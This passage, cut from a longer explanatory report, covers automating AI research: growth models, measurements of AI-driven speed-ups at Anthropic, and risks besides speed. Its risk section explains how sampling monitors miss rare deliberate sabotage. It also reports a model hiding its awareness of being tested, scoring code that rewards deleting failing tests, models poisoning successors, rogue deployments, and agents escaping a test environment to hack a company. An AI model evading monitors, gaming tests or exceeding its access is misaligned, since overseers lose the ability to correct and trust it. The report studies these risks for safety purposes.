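Data is harder to get in biology, where the answers have to come from laboratories and patients. A shortage of data may therefore limit AI systems' progress in other fields more than their progress in AI research. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited compute might not make present kinds of AI good at tasks whose results nobody can score automatically.

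### Work that stays with people

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI systems take over 90 days of the work, leaving 10 for people. If the AI systems work 20 times as fast as people did, their part takes 4.5 days and the whole project takes 14.5. If they work a thousand times as fast, the project still takes slightly more than 10 days. In general, if people have to do a share h of the work, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/h. With h at 10%, AI research could run up to ten times as fast, and then it would stop accelerating, whatever the value of r.

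A tenfold speed-up would still compress a decade of work into a year, but an explosion would need the human share to keep shrinking. At 5% the maximum speed-up is 20 times, and at 1% it is 100 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds its model around the distinction between efficiency, which is how much research AI systems get done per unit of compute on the tasks they can do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks they can do. Most other models assume full automation from the start and include only efficiency.

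Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks will resist automation and make up the last 10%, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest. Judging which questions and data are worth pursuing may be one such task, since the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did badly at it. A company could avoid some of this work by running every plausible experiment instead of asking an expert to choose, but that takes more compute. Chan and colleagues also cite a theoretical model of both software and hardware, by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and others, in which fast enough automation leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks.

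Treating progress as growth in the number of researchers also implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reasonably rejects this as implausible. Ord says that such models describe a "labour explosion" and do not model the growth of intelligence itself. They could therefore overestimate or underestimate progress. If talent matters much more than numbers, millions of mediocre AI researchers would achieve little, but a modest gain in their ability could speed up research more than the models predict.

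### The time each round takes

Researchers can't use a new model until its months-long training run ends, no matter how many of them a company has. Chan and colleagues mention two ways to lose less time. Developers can keep improving a finished model with further training and better scaffolds, and they can train more efficiently to reach a given level of ability sooner. How far either approach can go is unclear.

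Ord builds his analysis on this delay. He calls the time one trip around the loop takes the "generation time", and shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each round takes at least three months, at most four rounds fit into a year, and four finite improvements, however large, add up to a finite improvement. The 29-month limit in the earlier example depends on treating progress as continuous, with every small gain feeding back immediately.

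Ord puts the generation time of an improvement loop at seconds for a redesigned scaffold, months for a better way of training the underlying model, and decades for a new generation of chip-making machinery. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine is one of these fast loops.

Ord's argument rules out growth to infinity, which few people expected, but still allows very fast growth. He finds it plausible that automation would first shorten each round until it reaches some minimum length, causing growth to accelerate. Growth would then continue at a steady but much higher rate, and finally level off as AI systems approach some limit. For example, if ability doubled in every round and the length of a round fell from a year to three months, yearly growth would go from twofold to sixteenfold and stay there. To people trying to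 keep up, that might not feel very different from an explosion. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, instead uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use to judge whether an outbreak will spread. It divides how much an improvement in AI helps later research by how much harder further progress becomes. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 3%, but slow reviews and failed tests let only 60% of the benefit reach the next system, leaving 1.8%. If the same improvement makes the next one 2% harder to find, the reproduction number is 1.8 ÷ 2, or 0.9, and the effect fades from one round to the next. If 80% of the benefit got through, the number would be 1.2 and the effect would compound.

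In the basic version of this model, hiring more people or buying more compute speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that AI has started to amplify itself, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may look ordinary for a while. The length of a development cycle limits how fast the amplification grows. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of a small improvement would take at least 23 months to double. The reproduction number falls again as ideas run out, so the amplification may last only until a line of research is exhausted.

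Burtsev also considers laboratories that learn from each other. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's, neither could sustain the process alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. All these figures are made up for illustration, as are the settings in Burtsev's simulations. He offers the model as a guide to what companies should measure, and nobody has yet measured a reproduction number for AI research.

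### Chip design, an older loop

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, calculated what would happen to the feedback loop in chip design if AI systems replaced the engineers. Suppose chips double in speed every two years, and the researchers who achieve this are programs running on the chips. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the process reaches infinite speed after four years.

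Real chip development did not follow this pattern, because people still did much of the design work and their brains did not speed up with the computers. As Ord explains, each improvement also took more researchers and capital than the last, and each new generation of chips has to be manufactured, which limits how quickly one can follow another. Progress was fast for a long time, but it depended on a steady increase in money and staff from outside the feedback loop.

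*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a test called self-sustaining acceleration, which is stricter than checking whether feedback exists. AI passes if it alone can make AI progress accelerate while human labor, training compute and other outside inputs stay the same. Chip-design tools never came close to passing. Chan and colleagues think that AI has not passed yet either, but that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

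AI does more of the work than design tools did, and improved software doesn't need a factory to produce it. But if progress in software turns out to require ever larger experiments, AI research will need ever more chips, and the feedback loop will still have to wait for factories to make them.

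## How much is AI already accelerating AI development?

The best available estimate covers only Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of access to internal data, concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from using AI in research. At about the same time, Anthropic's employees said that the company's newest model made them around 12 times as productive. Both figures could be right, because employees' productivity is a different measure from the pace of model improvement.

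The share of code that AI writes is different from a researcher's uplift, which is the factor by which AI raises that person's speed or output. AI can write nearly all of the code and save engineers very little time if they spend as long checking it as they used to spend writing their own. Uplift is also different from the company's rate of progress, which is how quickly its models improve. That rate also depends on the company's computing hardware and on how hard the next improvement is to find.

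### Eight times as much code

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's leadership estimates that AI writes more than 90% of the company's code, counting scripts and experimental code. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did before coding agents.

Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for writing code and five for reading, choosing experiments and interpreting results. If a coding agent makes the coding eight times as fast and the project needs the same code as before, the coding takes about 0.6 days and the whole project about 5.6. The researcher then finishes about 1.8 times as many projects, and produces about 1.8 times as much code, in the same period. Even if coding were instant, both would only double.

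To produce eight times as much code per day, the researcher has to write more code for each project. They could keep spending five days on coding and use the extra code to test more variants of an idea and build better tools for displaying the results. The project would still take ten days, and it would be better, but probably not eight times as valuable.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates how much more valuable in a note whose title begins "Because 8 ≈ e²". He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a standard economic model of a researcher who spends half their time on code, research output is proportional to the square root of the code multiplied by the square root of the other work. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives

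√8 ≈ 2.8

times the research output. Since 8 is roughly e², the answer is roughly e. Kwa finds that every model he considers puts the uplift from coding agents above 2.

The lower limit comes from the case where non-coding work is a strict bottleneck, so extra code is useless. In that case, code output in the example above could only double. Because it rose eightfold, Kwa infers that the extra code must have some value. A reader of Kwa's post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that this inference holds only if non-coding work originally took half the time and researchers don't waste code. If coding originally took only a quarter of the time, the same formula would give an uplift of 1.7.

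The more serious problem is waste, because when code takes almost no effort to produce, people keep code they would never have bothered to write themselves. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did. His argument makes a substantial uplift likely, but the figure of 2 depends on the code's quality, which he assumes rather than measures.

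### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys are the most direct way to learn about uplift. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. The company thought the true number was somewhat lower. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls in October about its most capable internal model. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had claimed for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because individual uplift is not the same as company-wide acceleration.

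METR (2026) asks about speed and value separately in its survey on AI use. Someone who finishes twice as many tasks may be spending the extra time on less valuable ones. METR considers surveys cheap and useful but flawed, mainly because people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

Experiments have a different weakness, which is that participants may hold back the tasks AI would speed up most. In an experiment by METR (2026), software developers submitted tasks and had to do some of them without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so METR thinks its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low.

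Anthropic has also used self-reports to assess risk. Its Risk Report of February 2026 argued, partly on the basis of an internal survey, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents and that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

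METR also criticized the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. This case turned out to be important because METR found such a speedup at Anthropic in the autumn.

In September the companies published figures on how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision as of August, up from less than 1% in February, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to hand over as the first 26% was, which is doubtful if companies automate the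 easiest work first.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced the "research intern" mentioned earlier. OpenAI defines it as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

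None of these numbers measures the rate of progress, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work while people still do the part that determines the overall speed. In a sceptical piece also from September, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. His reading is compatible with rapid progress on other tasks, because a model can get much better at clearly specified, automatically scored problems without getting better at the messier ones that researchers face.

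### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and code statistics, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic denied a few requests and later redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment on several of the main points.

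The most important published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a comment on LessWrong, gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies a previous trend of about 15.

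METR's broader conclusion also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the project's staff think Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within the team. A factor of 1.3 would be small enough to have many ordinary explanations.

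The result depends partly on three models that Anthropic had not released, whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos brought a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. The LessWrong commenter, who redrew METR's graph in several ways, prefers the explanation that Mythos brought a jump and scores then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. With so few recent models, it is hard to tell a large acceleration from a jump followed by a smaller acceleration.

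METR lists several reasons why its estimate could be too high. The index concentrates on tasks with verifiable answers, where reinforcement learning improves models most easily. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. High benchmark scores can also exaggerate how useful a model is. METR's *Notes* summarize a March 2026 study in which software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests.

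The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects outside the laboratory.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 8 of the extra 10 points, so it has raised the pace from 10 to 18, slightly less than a doubling.

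In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rodriguez argues that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted so long. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the detailed reasoning behind the 80%.

Faster progress is hard to attribute to AI doing research, as an analysis by Epoch AI shows. Three of its four measures of AI capabilities show faster progress than the trend since 2023 would predict, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one at Anthropic without AI doing any of the research. METR may have seen good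 evidence against a similar explanation for 2026, but outsiders cannot check it.

Anthropic's own estimates were lower but close. Its public Risk Report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz cites that month's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the documentation for Haiku 5.5, which estimated about 1.7. METR's later figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer unreleased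 models.

The difference between 1.7 and 2 is well within the margin of error, but it matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has.

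In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An Associated Press article carried by KSL quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

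### The uplift needed to double progress

Cotra uses the company's progress to infer how much AI is helping its researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

In Cotra's calculation, models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute 5 of the 10 points a year. If compute still contributes 5, a total of 20 requires 15 from algorithms, three times as much as before. If algorithms already contributed more than half, a smaller multiple is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

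Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so if compute for experiments stays fixed, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labor. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take 4 to 9 times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that the uplift needed today is about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

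This tenfold uplift is like making each researcher work ten times as fast, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

Cotra's figure is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's employees report. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it depends heavily on her assumption about experiments. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, the square would become a cube and the initial uplift would have to be between 8 and 27.

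The same calculation also works in reverse, starting from the uplift of 2.8 in Kwa's example. On Cotra's assumptions, that uplift makes algorithmic progress √2.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. If algorithms and compute each contributed half of the original progress, the company's overall progress would be only about a third faster. Kwa's figure covers only coding agents and comes from second-quarter data, so later models may well have provided much more uplift. But if uplift is still near 3, either AI is not the main cause of the doubling or this simple model is wrong.

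### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

An AI-driven doubling could still be a one-time gain. In July 2026, Tom Cunningham and his colleagues judged in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration if compute and other outside inputs stayed fixed. METR's later findings do not contradict this, because Anthropic's training compute grew throughout the period. METR ruled out a change in the growth of compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not observe what would happen if that growth stopped.

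In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction. METR's findings strongly persuade him that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had thought, but they only moderately raise his estimate of the chance that an intelligence explosion will follow. He divides the feedback loop into three steps and considers how METR's evidence bears on each.

The evidence is strongest for the first step, from better models to more research labor, because a moderate rise in the models' ability seems to have brought a large rise in the work they do. The second step, from more labor to more total research effort, could fail if experiments run short of compute. A doubling has already happened without that shortage stopping it, so Davidson rejects the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, which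 he had always thought more likely than an early one. The third step is from research effort to better models. Some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which made improvements easier to find, and he takes this as mild evidence that research effort yields more than he had expected.

METR looked directly for bottlenecks and found no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR says it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Twelve months is also too short to settle whether progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

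People still do a large part of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and METR concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. The researchers did describe "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay of 30 November, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that no AI system can yet produce the next generation by itself, but that one might be able to before long.

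Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in response to METR that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands against its threshold.

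## What risks does automated AI research carry besides speed?

If AI systems did most AI research, there would be risks even if the field advanced no faster than it does now. Few people could follow the research in detail, the systems doing it would have access to their company's most valuable code, and outsiders might not know it was happening. Some of these risks come with any large group of capable agents, while others arise because these agents' work goes into building the next agents.

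### More output than people can read

Lermen estimates that an AI research agent reasoning without a break on current hardware would generate about 1,000 tokens a second, so 10,000 agents would generate 10 million a second, or about 10¹² a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute, 40 hours a week, can read about 6 × 10⁸ words a week, or roughly 10⁸ a day. The agents would therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the readers could read. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven months, the ratio would reach about a million in four years.

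The number of agents is plausible. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, predicted that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory would grow to tens and then hundreds of thousands. The output per agent is more doubtful. In the RE-Bench runs that Chan and colleagues used for their workforce estimate, models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours, or roughly 17 a second if the runs lasted the full eight hours. At that rate, 10,000 agents working around the clock would write only about 150 times as much as the thousand readers could read. Lermen answers that a company would not leave its chips idle, so other agents would use them while some waited for results. He also assumes enough compute for all the experiments.

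People don't need to read most of this text, just as they don't need to read a colleague's every thought and abandoned draft. The amount of work put into use is a better measure of the reviewing load. Anthropic's daily code output has risen eightfold since 2024, a figure that also appears in Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. That increase is hard on reviewers, but it is far smaller than a factor of 10,000. However, people who check only the finished code will miss what an agent did along the way, such as copying data it had no permission to use.

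Reading a random sample of runs works well for finding common faults but very badly for finding rare, deliberate ones. If a typical run takes 500,000 tokens, 10¹² tokens a day amount to two million runs, of which the thousand readers could read about 200 in full. If one run in a hundred contains a certain fault, the chance that it appears in at least one of those 200 is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only one of the two million runs contains an act of sabotage, the chance of picking it that day is one in 10,000.

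To find the rare ones, companies would need AI systems to read everything. Lermen describes a plan from Google DeepMind in which monitors that use little compute pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. If the first monitor raised a false alarm on one run in a thousand, it would flag 2,000 innocent runs a day, ten times as many as the readers could read in full. A second monitor could narrow these down or point people to the suspicious passages. This seems feasible, so volume alone does not make oversight impossible, but people would see only what the monitors selected. Chan and colleagues write that using AI reliably for oversight is an unsolved problem and that recent models have become harder to oversee. Lermen adds that building a trustworthy monitor is a task for alignment research, which he expects automation to help less than capabilities research.

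Some monitors rely on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that reasoning can be incomplete. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, probes of the model's internal activity found signs in 29% of transcripts that it recognized it was being tested, but it mentioned this in only about 1%. Researchers have also trained models to reason partly in internal numbers instead of words. Lermen points out that an automated researcher looking for efficiency might adopt such a method and make its successors harder to monitor without intending to hide anything. Any company with thousands of agents has too much output to read, but only agents that do AI research can change how readable the next generation's reasoning will be.

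### Fewer people who would notice a problem

Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the expertise to recognize problems and the chances to notice them. A researcher who reads a model's answers to learn why its score fell may discover that the model has started flattering its users. An agent with the same assignment might restore the score and report only that. After some years, a company might have few people left who had ever closely examined a faulty model.

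People also check less when a system is usually right. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation in which people double-checked less after the first few good results. Frequent false alarms have a similar effect. Even after a correct alarm, people still need to work out why the model is misbehaving and how to fix it.

Automation can erode skills in any occupation, but in AI research the people who lose them are those who would have to find and repair faults in the AI systems that replaced them. Their understanding of these systems is already incomplete. Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks developers grow large models more than they design them. Researchers can study individual mechanisms without being able to explain a whole model.

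Nobody knows how much expertise researchers have lost so far, and Chan and colleagues do not measure it. According to the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (November 2026), people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This gives them many chances to notice a problem. The concern is stronger for a later stage, when AI systems also make those judgments.

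### Flaws that pass to the next model

A model's flaws can reach its successor by accident. Developers already use models to write training examples and build training environments. An agent might write a program that scores the next model's coding tasks and gives full marks to code that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The next model would then learn to delete tests. If it went on to write the scoring programs for its own successor, those programs may reward the same trick.

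The AI Security Institute observes that the more AI research AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, reports that researchers found some unwanted traits passing from one model to another through training data.

A model could also do this on purpose. Chan and colleagues warn that, without enough oversight, a misaligned system (one whose aims differ from its developers') could "poison" the development of its successors. It might, for example, slip in training data that gives them the same aims. They cite no case of it happening, so this risk is much more speculative than accidental inheritance.

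Many flaws would not last, because developers have a strong reason to find and remove any that lower test scores. Flaws that raise scores or leave them unchanged, like the scoring error in the example, are the most likely to survive. Developers can normally respond to a bad model by going back to an earlier one, retraining or pausing. But an earlier model doesn't help if it has the same flaw, and developers may not know when the flaw first appeared. Lermen fears that a strongly superhuman system could resist all three measures.

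This risk is more specific to automated AI research than the others, because an agent that writes bad training code can damage every model trained with it, rather than a single shop that uses its code. Thickstun told the Los Angeles Times that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which is a fair objection to calling the link itself new. With automation, though, people choose and check less of what passes from one generation to the next.

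### Insider access

Research agents need much of the access that a company gives its own staff. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organization RAND, describe this as "insider-level access" to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and consider it already a security problem. An attacker who gained control of one agent could steal a model, and could also subtly influence future systems by making small changes to data or training code.

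Outsiders can get into AI companies. Scribner reports that independent security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI in July 2026. Agents may also be easier than people to subvert in large numbers. Thousands of copies of one model probably share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one could work on all, whereas an attacker would have to deceive or bribe human employees one at a time.

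An agent could also misuse its access without any attacker involved. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged it plausible that agents built on these models could set up a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own without any human's knowledge, and that they might have a reason to try. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, so this kind of behavior is not limited to agents doing AI research.

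Research agents differ from other AI agents mainly in what they can access. A research agent that exceeds its permissions may be able to alter the next model, while a customer-service agent that does so may expose customers' records. Companies can narrow an agent's permissions or cut it off from outside networks, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring such isolation for some systems. Isolation makes theft and escape harder but does less to prevent tampering, because an agent that improves training code has to be able to change it.

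### Use before release

Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing, because they use these systems internally first. In a recent example, Anthropic invited METR to assess its models, and the assessment identifies the three unreleased ones only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

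Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by AI companies on how much of their research AI does, how much compute they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. CSET, the Georgetown center that held the 2025 workshop, says the available information depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Some governments have passed transparency laws for advanced AI, but these don't focus on the automation of research.

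Government testing may come too late to help. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* describes an American testing framework, known mainly from press reports, that encourages companies to share a model with the government only when it is close to public release. A company's employees reportedly can't use a model once it has been shared, so a company that wants to use one for research would have a good reason to delay sharing it.

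A delay between using a model internally and releasing it matters even at an ordinary pace of progress. Outside researchers and customers can find faults in a model once it is released, but by then it may have helped train its successor. A company can keep any kind of AI system to itself, but the incentive is unusually strong for research agents, because the company can profit from their work without selling access to them and may prefer that its competitors don't have them.

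### A sudden lead and the checks on power

Courts, legislatures, companies and states can restrain one another partly because none is far more capable than the rest. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could end this balance. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and its rivals might threaten or attack it to prevent that. A group with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers.

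Most of this argument depends on speed, because a lead of a few months means little if progress is slow. The exception is that automation could make it easier to seize power. Chan and colleagues note that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation this requires. That applies to any capable agents that replace soldiers or officials, but a similar problem could arise inside an AI company. Executives who wanted to train a model that secretly served their own interests would now need help from engineers, any of whom could refuse or alert the public, whereas with automated researchers they might need hardly anyone.

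Chan and colleagues also give reasons for optimism. Faster AI research could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, a large benefit, though one that does nothing to keep power in check. Defenses could speed up too. In cybersecurity, attack and defense are both largely digital and might keep pace with each other, and in areas where defense has the advantage, better AI could make conflict less likely. Biology is less favorable to defense, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. New technologies may still have to wait for physical experiments and supply chains, which would make it slower to turn a software lead into military power.

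Rivals may also catch up. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between open models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones at four to eight months, and says it has narrowed over two years. At today's pace, a lead of that size seems unlikely to overturn the balance between states. But if progress became ten times as fast and the delay stayed the same, the lead would equal three to seven years of progress at today's pace. The real lead may also be longer, because comparisons of released models leave out the time a company uses a model internally before releasing it.

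Attempts to prevent such a concentration of power could contribute to it. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favors. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think it is unclear to what extent automated AI research poses severe risks. They support some preparation but oppose new regulatory bodies that are easy to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

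## Is this work more dangerous than other capabilities research?

Many of the dangers people fear from AI, such as someone using a model to design a pathogen or break into computer networks, have little to do with AI research. People who consider research on automating machine learning more dangerous than work on those abilities usually argue that it would make all the other dangers arrive faster than anyone could deal with them.

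### The argument from speed

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* makes this argument most directly, though Forethought describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. The note calls the ability to do AI research, including chip design, "the most worrying capability". Forethought expects progress to become extremely fast once AI systems can do all of this work. A company could then move from systems that are easy to control to far more capable ones before anyone had learned how to control them. Governments would have little time to respond to many new technologies arriving at once, and a small lead over rivals could become a decisive advantage. Forethought thinks these problems arise only or mainly because of the speed.

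Suppose engineered pathogens will become a serious threat after ten more years of AI progress at today's pace, and the vaccines and sensors that could contain them take six years to develop. The defenses would be ready four years before the threat. If AI progress doubled in speed but the defenses still took six years, the threat would arrive a year before they were ready, even though nobody had done any extra work on pathogens.

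The result depends on the numbers, though. If the defenses took twelve years, the defenders would be late even at today's pace. If AI also cut the work on defenses from six years to three, they would be ready in time despite the faster progress. Forethought's "only" is therefore too strong. Its argument works best for dangers that people could prepare for, but with defenses that depend on things AI may not speed up much, such as laws, factories or human understanding.

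Anthropic, which is automating its own research, partly agrees. It says full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems, and would make securing and monitoring those systems much more important. But Anthropic and Forethought are both writing about an ability that AI systems might acquire. Whether automation research is the most dangerous kind of research also depends on how much of that ability comes from research aimed at producing it.

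### What AI researchers told interviewers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from non-profits and the rest of the industry. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, given by 18, was close to Forethought's: it is a "meta risk" that would amplify the others. Seventeen worried that AI would advance faster than people and institutions could understand or control it.

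The interviewers invited 182 people. They found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, several of them on self-improving models or AI for science, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. They looked for critics as well as believers, but people who had given the subject little thought were unlikely to be in the sample. Agreement by 20 of the 25 therefore does not mean that 80% of AI researchers agree. The participants also compared risks, not kinds of research, and ranking a risk among the worst does not mean ranking it first.

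Sixteen of the 25 participants expressed doubts about explosive growth at some point, and 20 were seriously worried, so at least 11 must have been both doubtful and worried. The two views are consistent, because even a moderate speed-up would leave less time to prepare.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Most of those who were not very concerned about the risks were also academics. Field (2026) also reports, in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, that 12 of the 21 participants with a clear opinion expected current scaling trends to be enough to automate AI research.

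The participants offered several explanations for the split. Company researchers have seen AI repeatedly do what critics said it could not. But people who believe in the technology are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These explanations don't show which group is right. So far, the measurements at Anthropic fit the company researchers' expectations better, although doubling the pace is still far from an explosion.

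Field also reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a statement warning that their companies could be close to automating AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. So the concern extends well beyond 25 volunteers, though all the signatories come from the group that already took the idea more seriously.

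### Five criteria and six kinds of research

A kind of research can be dangerous in one respect and harmless in another, so a ranking has to say what it is comparing. Five criteria cover most of the arguments:

- **Effect on the rate of progress:** how much the work speeds up later AI research.
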